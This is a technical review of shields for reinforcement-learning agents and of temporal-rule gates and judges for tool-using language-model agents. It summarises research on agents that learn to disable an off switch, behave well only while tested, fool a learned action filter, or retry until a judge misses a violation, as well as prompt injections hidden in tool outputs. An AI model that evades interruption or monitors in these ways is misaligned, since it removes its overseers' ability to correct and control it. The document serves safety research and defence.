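Pranger and Könighofer report a 2026 experiment in which an agent has to reach a goal while an opponent chases it. With a shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. They explain that it could concentrate on the task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. An agent trained this way may be unable to avoid the opponent once the shield is removed.

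*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with the two-player Snake game from an earlier section. The agents were now neural networks that trained for 270,000 steps. One trained without a shield. Another trained behind a strict shield, which blocked every action with a risk of collision above 1 per cent. Two more trained behind what the paper calls informed shields, which also gave the agent a reward of −100 for every action they blocked. One of these was strict, and the other tolerated a risk of up to 50 per cent. Each agent then played 1,000 games without any shield and 1,000 with the strict one:

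| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

All four agents played about equally well with a shield, but the agent trained without one was clearly the best when the shield was removed. Punishing blocked actions reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. The paper's tentative explanation is that an agent learns less from being punished for an action that could later lead to a collision than from the collision itself.

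The agents had also learned different styles of play. In this version of the game, a player can win by eating all its apples or by cutting off the other snake, which means going dangerously close to it. All three agents trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the opponent. The theory of the shielded MDP would lead us to expect this, because a risky style brings more reward when the shield prevents crashes.

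*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) compared two ways of removing a shield in six grid environments where the agent sees only part of the state. The tasks included reaching a goal without colliding with obstacles or moving robots. One method removed the shield suddenly during training. The other gradually lowered the probability that the shield was active at each step from 1 to 0. The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 training episodes for one of the learning algorithms, REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments. Each episode can have at most one violation.

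| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The paper describes agents that suddenly lose their shield as overly reliant on it, but they broke the rules less often than agents that had never had one. This is the opposite of the result in Snake. The difference is probably due to how often the agents earned a reward. A Snake player eats apples frequently, so even an unshielded agent can learn both to eat and to avoid collisions. In the grid environments, rewards were rare and unshielded agents often failed to learn the task at all. In one of them, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal in about 47 steps with one. The shield let the agents experience success, and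 some of what they learned remained useful without it.

Fading the shield out worked well. There may have been few violations during learning partly because the shield stayed mostly active for so long, but this doesn't explain why there were also few afterwards. An agent apparently learns from its mistakes when it faces their consequences a few at a time. Some of these mistakes are real violations, however, which a designer can accept in a simulator but perhaps not on a road. Neither study supports removing a shield where violations are unacceptable, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the shield must remain in place after deployment.

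### Which agents take the shield into account?

Relying on a shield is different from trying to get around it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, provide a theory of the second problem. They add one element to the MDP, a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is simply the policy's own probability of choosing a. With a shield, it is 0 for blocked actions, and the permitted ones share the remaining probability. The function can also describe a supervisor who sometimes interrupts a robot, or damage to the robot's motors. They call the result a modified-action MDP.

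An agent might respond to such modifications in two ways. It might steer towards states where they hinder it less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. Or it might change its policy to avoid being modified at the current step, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects the policy. They call this an adversarial policy incentive. A temporal-logic shield checks only the trace and the proposed action, so the agent gains nothing by disguising its policy. It can avoid modification at the current step only by proposing an action that the shield permits, which is the purpose of the shield. The state incentive is the more serious concern, as in the example of the hidden revocation button.

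Whether an agent has these incentives depends on what its learning algorithm optimises. Suppose a robot walks down a corridor to a goal worth 10. In half of all runs, a supervisor stops it partway and it earns nothing. The robot can disable the interruption by making a detour to a button, but the detour lowers the reward to 9. Without discounting, walking straight on is worth 5 on average, and pressing the button is worth 9.

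- Evolution strategies try out many complete policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They compare 5 with 9, so the robot presses the button.
- Q-learning values a state by the best action available there, according to its current estimates. At the supervisor's position, the best action is "forward", and whenever the robot has really moved forward, it has earned 10. Interruptions count as a different action, "stop", so they don't lower the estimate for "forward". The robot compares 10 with 9 and ignores the button.
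- Sarsa values a state by the next action instead of the best one. This can mean the action that the policy would choose or the action that is executed. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Virtual Sarsa. It arrives at 10, like Q-learning, and ignores the button.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is executed. Its estimate for the supervisor's position is the average of 10 and 0, so it compares 5 with 9 and presses the button.

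Langlois and Everitt prove the general versions of these claims. Maximising total reward creates both incentives, while the objectives behind Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa create neither. Empirical Sarsa has the state incentive but not the policy incentive, because it accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores them at the current one. In some environments, no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's objective.

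Langlois and Everitt then trained all four algorithms on two small grid environments from an earlier collection of safety tests. In the first, a supervisor may prevent the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but afterwards many of the agent's actions are random. They used a smaller grid than the original and biased the random steps away from the goal.

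| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

The entries show the most likely behaviour after 100 million training steps, over 15 runs of each algorithm. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed. No algorithm did well on both tests. An agent that ignores modifications, such as Q-learning, disregards both the off switch and the effects of whisky, so it is easy to interrupt but does not avoid damage to itself. An agent that allows for modifications tries to avoid both the off switch and the effects of whisky.

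A third environment had a supervisor who tested the agent in a simulation before letting it act for real. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the test and exploited a flaw in the reward afterwards. The supervisor kept catching Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which earned less reward. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably preferable because their failures reveal that something is wrong with the reward. They also cite a 2018 study by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool an action filter that was itself a trained model. Even when a shield is computed from a safety game rather than trained, the program that supplies its labels may well be a trained model, and an agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

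The results come from tiny environments and textbook versions of each algorithm. Langlois and Everitt did not test policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy according to the total reward that follows its choices. If such a method records the agent's proposed actions, it estimates the same quantity that evolution strategies maximise, so it would probably respond to a shield in the same way.

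### Bookkeeping decides whether Q-learning ignores a shield

Q-learning ignores the off switch only because it credits the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if it credited the proposed action instead, the modification would become part of the environment, and the agent would learn to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it would learn to disable the off switch. The second bookkeeping method of Alshiekh and colleagues has this effect, because it gives the proposed action the reward earned by its replacement. The choice of which action to credit therefore helps determine whether the agent has a reason to interfere with whatever triggers the shield.

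A preemptive shield has the same effect if the algorithm uses the shield's list of permitted actions throughout. The maximum in the formula for V(s, q) then covers only those actions, so the agent gives "Revoked" a low value and may hide the button to avoid it. To make the agent ignore the shield, a designer would have to include blocked actions in the maximum and credit only the actions the agent actually executes.

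Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified MDP if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. They note that ordinary exploration can't ensure this when something else modifies the actions. The supervisor at the off switch interrupts the agent only some of the time, so the agent can still try every action. A hard shield never executes a blocked action, so the theorem's condition fails for exactly the actions that matter here. Langlois and Everitt don't draw this inference themselves.

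Without the theorem, the outcome may depend on arbitrary details of the learning setup. Suppose the email assistant starts with a Q-value of 0 for every action. After a customer revokes access, the shield blocks every message, so the estimate for sending stays at 0. If each step of waiting gives a reward of −0.1, the estimate for waiting falls below 0, and the assistant proposes a forbidden message at every step. With a starting value of 20, the assistant would overestimate the value of the period after a revocation, and it might even encourage customers to revoke access. A neural network would instead estimate the value of a blocked message from similar situations in which sending was allowed.

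A designer could meet the condition by executing the blocked actions in a simulator, where they do no harm. The assistant would then learn that reminders after a revocation bring a reward of 10, and it would keep proposing them behind the real shield. It would get less reward than an assistant that plans around the shield, but it would have no reason to hide the button, and the company could see from the log of blocked messages which plan the reward favours.

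## How do temporal constraints work on language-model agents?

The agents in the previous section learned from rewards while a shield corrected their actions. An assistant built on a language model has usually finished training before anyone adds a gate to check its actions. It receives no rewards while it works, and a blocked action doesn't change the model, so it can't learn over thousands of attempts that hiding a revocation button increases its reward. But training has given it tendencies, such as trying to complete whatever task a user sets. It also receives the gate's refusals in the conversation and can respond to them within the same session.

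A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are short pieces of structured text that name a function and its arguments, such as "look up order" and an order number. An ordinary program runs the function and adds the output to the conversation. A gate checks each call against a temporal rule before the program runs it, and blocks any call that would break the rule.

### Agent-C, from a rule to a tool call

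*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate of this kind called Agent-C. One test policy requires a retail agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking, even though it had a guard, DynaGuard, a second language model that judges calls against a written policy.

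Agent-C handles the same policy in four steps.

1. A developer writes the rule in a small language. "Before" says that a call to one tool needs an earlier call to another, and "After" says that it needs a later one. Other predicates constrain every call to a tool, require at least one call, or require two calls in order. The conditions can refer to a call's arguments, to the outputs of earlier calls and to the databases behind the tools.

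2. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which can quantify over steps and data. For Sofia Li's order, the main part is: for every step t at which the agent calls get_order_details, there is an earlier step t′ at which it called find_user_id_by_email, and the output at t′ was the owner of the order requested at t. Ordinary LTL would need separate propositions for every order and owner.

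3. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and asks a solver whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule. If none could, the trace is now a bad prefix, and Agent-C rejects the call. This is the monitor from earlier sections, extended to rules about data.

4. After a rejection, the model tries again. If Agent-C has access to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, it deletes the rejected call and lets the model write another, with a penalty on repeating the first. Commercial providers don't expose these probabilities in full, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures it inserts a harmless call that reports an error.

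Post-posed shields have to choose a replacement action. Agent-C avoids this difficulty in the fourth step by leaving the choice to the model, so the gate doesn't rank the allowed actions. The replacement then reflects the model's tendencies, and a model that strongly tends toward finishing a task may well propose the nearest variant that the rule allows.

"After" rules are harder to enforce. If the agent must close every file it opens, the solver never rejects a call for leaving a file open, because the agent could still close it later. When the model tries to end the session with a file still open, Agent-C can only record that the session ended in an error. The correctness theorem for whole sessions covers only sessions that end without a recorded error.

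### Conformance and utility

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They measured conformance, the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility, the percentage in which it also did what the customer needed. One of the baselines was AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response such as blocking the call.

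| Agent and guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |
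| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |

The perfect conformance follows from the design, provided that the formulas capture the policy, so the utility figures are more informative. The gate usually raises utility here, because a task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure and a rejected call gives the agent another chance to do the task properly. The gain is large for the small model and only a few points for the two commercial ones.

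The gate made more difference when the customer asked for something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard followed the policy in 24 per cent and carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent. With Agent-C, it followed the policy in all 17.

In two of the rules, the formula is less strict than the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" instead of requiring the card to be in that account. A refund to someone else's gift card would pass unless another rule or the tool itself checks who owns the card.

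The policy also requires the customer's explicit agreement before certain changes. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, that records this agreement in the trace. The gate can require that record, but the agent creates it. In the earlier deployment rule example, the worry was that an agent might set the approval flag itself. This design has the agent do so, and relies on it to have understood the customer correctly.

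### Duties, reminders and a refusal to stop

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, both written in a version of LTL for finite traces. An assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and a guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The paper's system, ContrAgent, builds both from tests that a program can compute exactly, such as whether the agent has called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls it has made. When data from outside breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold that data from the agent, whereas the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues permit everything once their abstraction has failed.

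ContrAgent also accepts rules that create duties. Under G(trigger → X tool), the agent must call a specified tool immediately after the trigger, and the gate rejects every other call until it does. Under G(trigger → F response), the agent has until the end of the session to respond. If it hasn't responded by then, ContrAgent reminds it, and records a failure if it still doesn't act.

The main live test used SOPBench, where some tasks are permitted under a company's operating procedure and others are not. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

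| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker agent, the prompt alone blocked only 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent because its verdicts don't depend on the agent's ability. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68 per cent. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent derives from, so independent replication would be useful.

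Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, go further and make the agent's task part of the specification. Their example is a manual for booking business trips:

- ¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance
- G(distance below 500 km → G ¬book flight)
- F(a booking succeeds)

The first two rules are prohibitions, which an agent can obey by doing nothing. The third is a goal. MENTOR uses all three to compute a game between the agent and its environment, much like the safety games behind earlier shields. In each state, it marks some calls as unsafe and others as progressing, meaning they help fulfil an open duty. It blocks the unsafe calls and recommends a progressing one. Up to a limit on the number of calls, it also prevents the agent from stopping while the booking is open, even though stopping is the null action for every prohibition in this report.

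Anand and colleagues do this because agents behind guards that only blocked calls often proposed the same blocked call repeatedly and never finished. They measured the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all five runs. For the model Gemma 4 on the Operations tasks, it was 51 per cent without a guard, 28 with DynaGuard, 62 with AgentSpec and 72 with MENTOR. The standard errors are about 7 points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec could be chance. The gap was clearer on a set of retail tasks, with 19 per cent for AgentSpec and 40 for MENTOR.

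| System | Form of the rules | Who writes them | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, conditions, response | people | baseline in the tests of the other systems' designers |
| Agent-C | ordering of calls, with conditions on data | people or a language model | conformance and utility |
| ContrAgent | assumptions and guarantees in finite-trace LTL | a language model, with human review | permitted tasks completed, forbidden tasks blocked |
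| MENTOR | LTL for the order of calls, separate constraints on arguments | a group of language models | five correct runs out of five |

The figures for different systems are not comparable, because the tasks, models and definitions of success all differ. AgentSpec may also be better than it looks here, because the designers of a rival system supplied AgentSpec's rules in both comparisons.

Unlike the others, MENTOR has a labeler, a language model that turns the user's request and any free-text outputs into propositions. In the travel example, business class requires an urgent reason, and agents without a shield often invented one. The labeler reads the request before the first call and records that it gives no urgent reason, so a reason the agent invents later has no effect. The temporal rule therefore depends on a language model's labels, which can be wrong. Small open models labeled poorly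 until Anand and colleagues fine-tuned one for the task.

### What a gate can enforce

In the preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which rules any gate of this sort could enforce. The gate intercepts each call before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another. It can't undo a call that has taken effect. Ray requires that the calls that take effect never break the rule, and that the gate not interfere with an agent whose proposed calls all obey it.

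Ray's main theorem is that a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the rule's bad prefixes. The proof is close to Schneider's argument about monitors that stop a program. If the rule is not a safety property, some trace breaks it without containing a bad prefix, and the gate has to allow every step of that trace. Ray's theorem also covers gates that block single calls, and rules about data with unlimited possible values, such as names and amounts.

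Ray gives "every payment is eventually confirmed" as an example of a rule that no gate can enforce. When the agent proposes the first payment, a confirmation may still follow, so the gate must allow it. If the confirmation never comes, the money is already gone. The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but a gate in front of irreversible actions has to decide at once, and substituting another call doesn't help either.

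The preprint mistakenly defines a gate as sound if no bad prefix ever takes effect. "Every payment is eventually confirmed" has no bad prefixes, so under this definition a gate that allows everything would enforce it, and the theorem would be false. The proof works if the definition instead requires any infinite sequence of executed calls to satisfy the rule itself, which is plainly what Ray intends.

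ContrAgent and MENTOR can remind an agent of a duty, refuse to let it finish and record a failure, but the theorem explains why they can't guarantee that it ever acts. A designer who needs a guarantee can choose a stricter safety property, such as "no second payment until the supplier has confirmed the first". This limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment, but it also blocks agents that would have obtained both confirmations later.

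### Three rules for an assistant that sends email and money

Ray follows one assistant under three rules:

1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day.
3. After the user revokes access, send nothing.

The third rule is the email rule from the start of this report, and the gate needs one bit of memory for it. The second requires a trustworthy clock and a running total for each recipient and day. With a cap of 500, a gate that has let through transfers of 300 and 150 to the same person on the same day blocks a further transfer of 100 but allows one of 50. The number of possible recipients is unlimited, but the gate stores totals only for those who have received something.

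Ray proves that a program can check in advance whether a set of such rules can ever block anything, if the rules use only totals that never decrease and compare them only with fixed limits. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero, no program can do this for every set of rules, because such rules can simulate any computer.

The first rule is harder to check than the others, even though it passes the do-nothing test and its monitor has only two states. It depends on the proposition "this message contains personal data", which no program computes exactly. A telephone number is easy to find, but "the patient we discussed, the one with the bakery" may identify someone just as well. A judge, typically another language model, therefore has to estimate whether the proposition is true.

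### False blocks and misses

The judge gives each proposed call a score s, and the gate blocks the call if s is at least some threshold θ. The gate can let a violation through (a miss) or stop a harmless call (a false block). Suppose a company's own telephone number in a signature scores 0.40 and the sentence about the baker scores 0.35. No threshold blocks the sentence about the baker without also blocking the signature. Lowering θ reduces misses but adds false blocks.

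The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that for any given information, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks. Only better information can lower that limit. Ray shows this with 123 pairs of descriptions of the same tool call. In each pair, one description says the instruction came from the user, who may give orders, and the other says it came from a tool's output, which may not. A judge given only the call could not distinguish the two versions. A judge with 7 billion parameters that was also given the source scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

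Ray chooses θ using a method with a statistical guarantee. The method sorts the scores of n known violations from lowest to highest and sets θ to the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down, where δ is the acceptable miss rate. If that position is 0, the gate blocks every call. With 17 known violations and δ at 5 per cent, the position is 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so the only certified gate blocks everything. With δ at 10 per cent, the position is 1.8, so the gate blocks every call that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring violation. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future violations resemble the known ones. For a session of 20 steps, the method divides δ by 20, so with δ at 10 per cent it needs at least 199 known violations before the gate can allow any calls.

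Ray applied this to 23 judges and 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a test set in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that tools return. At 5 per cent, every judge's gate blocked everything. At 10 per cent, the gate with the model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1 per cent of the violations and blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. This was partly because the judges received only the instruction, not its source. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6 per cent and falsely blocked 3 per cent. How many harmless actions a cautious gate blocks therefore depends heavily on how clearly the judge's input shows a violation.

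These guarantees also assume that nobody is trying to fool the judge. In Ray's tests, one fixed addition to the text significantly raised the miss rate for 8 of 11 judges.

### What the agent does after a block

An agent can try as often as it likes under an exact rule, because every forbidden call fails, but a fallible judge may miss a violation on any attempt. If the judge misses 5 per cent of violations and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 20 violations has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of getting at least one through. Agent-C regenerates a call until one passes, which is harmless under an exact rule but could, with a judge, mean retrying until the judge misses a violation.

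How much the gate has to block also depends on how the agent reacts to a block. Ray compares two agents that behave identically without a gate. Each makes a first proposal that may be a violation, then a harmless one. If a gate blocks the first proposal, the second agent may propose a new violation, while the first agent won't. Suppose that the judge can't distinguish any of these proposals, that each doubtful one has a 0.5 probability of being a violation, and that the designer tolerates no misses. The gate must then block one proposal from the first agent and two from the second, so on average it stops 0.5 harmless proposals from the first and 1 from the second. Records of the two agents without a gate would look the same, so a designer couldn't use them to determine which case applies.

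For an environment with a known, finite model, Ray derives the best gate. Let p be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, λ the cost of letting a violation through and w the cost of a false block. The gate should block if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where Γ is the expected future cost after blocking minus the expected future cost after allowing. If blocking doesn't affect the future, Γ is 0 and the gate blocks when p is at least w/(w + λ). With a leak counted as 99 times as bad as a false block, that is a probability of 1 per cent. If blocking tends to provoke something worse, Γ is positive and the gate should let more suspicious calls through. This gate is a planner in the full sense, because it chooses between allowing and blocking by their forecast consequences.

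Ray also ran a real agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo with hidden instructions in the tool outputs. Each row of the table covers 949 sessions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters, θ = 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters, θ = 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

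The first gate stopped most attacks because it blocked most calls, harmful or not. In the largest group of tasks, where no attack had succeeded, it blocked 85 per cent of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26 to 16 per cent. The second gate interfered little with the tasks, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

In a rerun of 389 matched sessions, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 5 as proof that blocking diverted the agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but some of the 5 may be chance, because successful attacks in the sessions without a gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs on the same tasks. ContrAgent's results on AgentDojo can't show whether blocking diverts agents, because Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, which don't show what the agent would have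 done after a block.

### Scores inside a proposition

Ray's first rule assigns no score to any trace. It forbids sending a message with personal data to an unapproved recipient and allows everything else. Writing a prohibition instead of a reward was supposed to avoid trade-offs, but enforcing the rule requires choosing θ, which means deciding how many harmless messages the company will block to prevent one leak.

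The score has a narrower role than a reward, though. It estimates whether a proposition is true of one message, and the agent gains nothing from a low score except getting that message past the gate. With a fixed threshold, the gate doesn't plan, and an idle assistant still can't break the rule. The company has decided how much errors of judgement matter, but it hasn't given the assistant anything to maximise.

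A designer can often keep such judgements out by choosing propositions that a program can compute, as ContrAgent does. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that harms that depend on the meaning of free text then need a separate check. Even the revocation rule is exact only if customers revoke access by pressing a button. If a customer can also revoke it by email and writes "I think we're done here", someone or something has to decide whether the proposition "revoke" is now true. A mistake means the assistant either keeps writing to a customer who asked it to stop or stops writing to one who was only saying goodbye.
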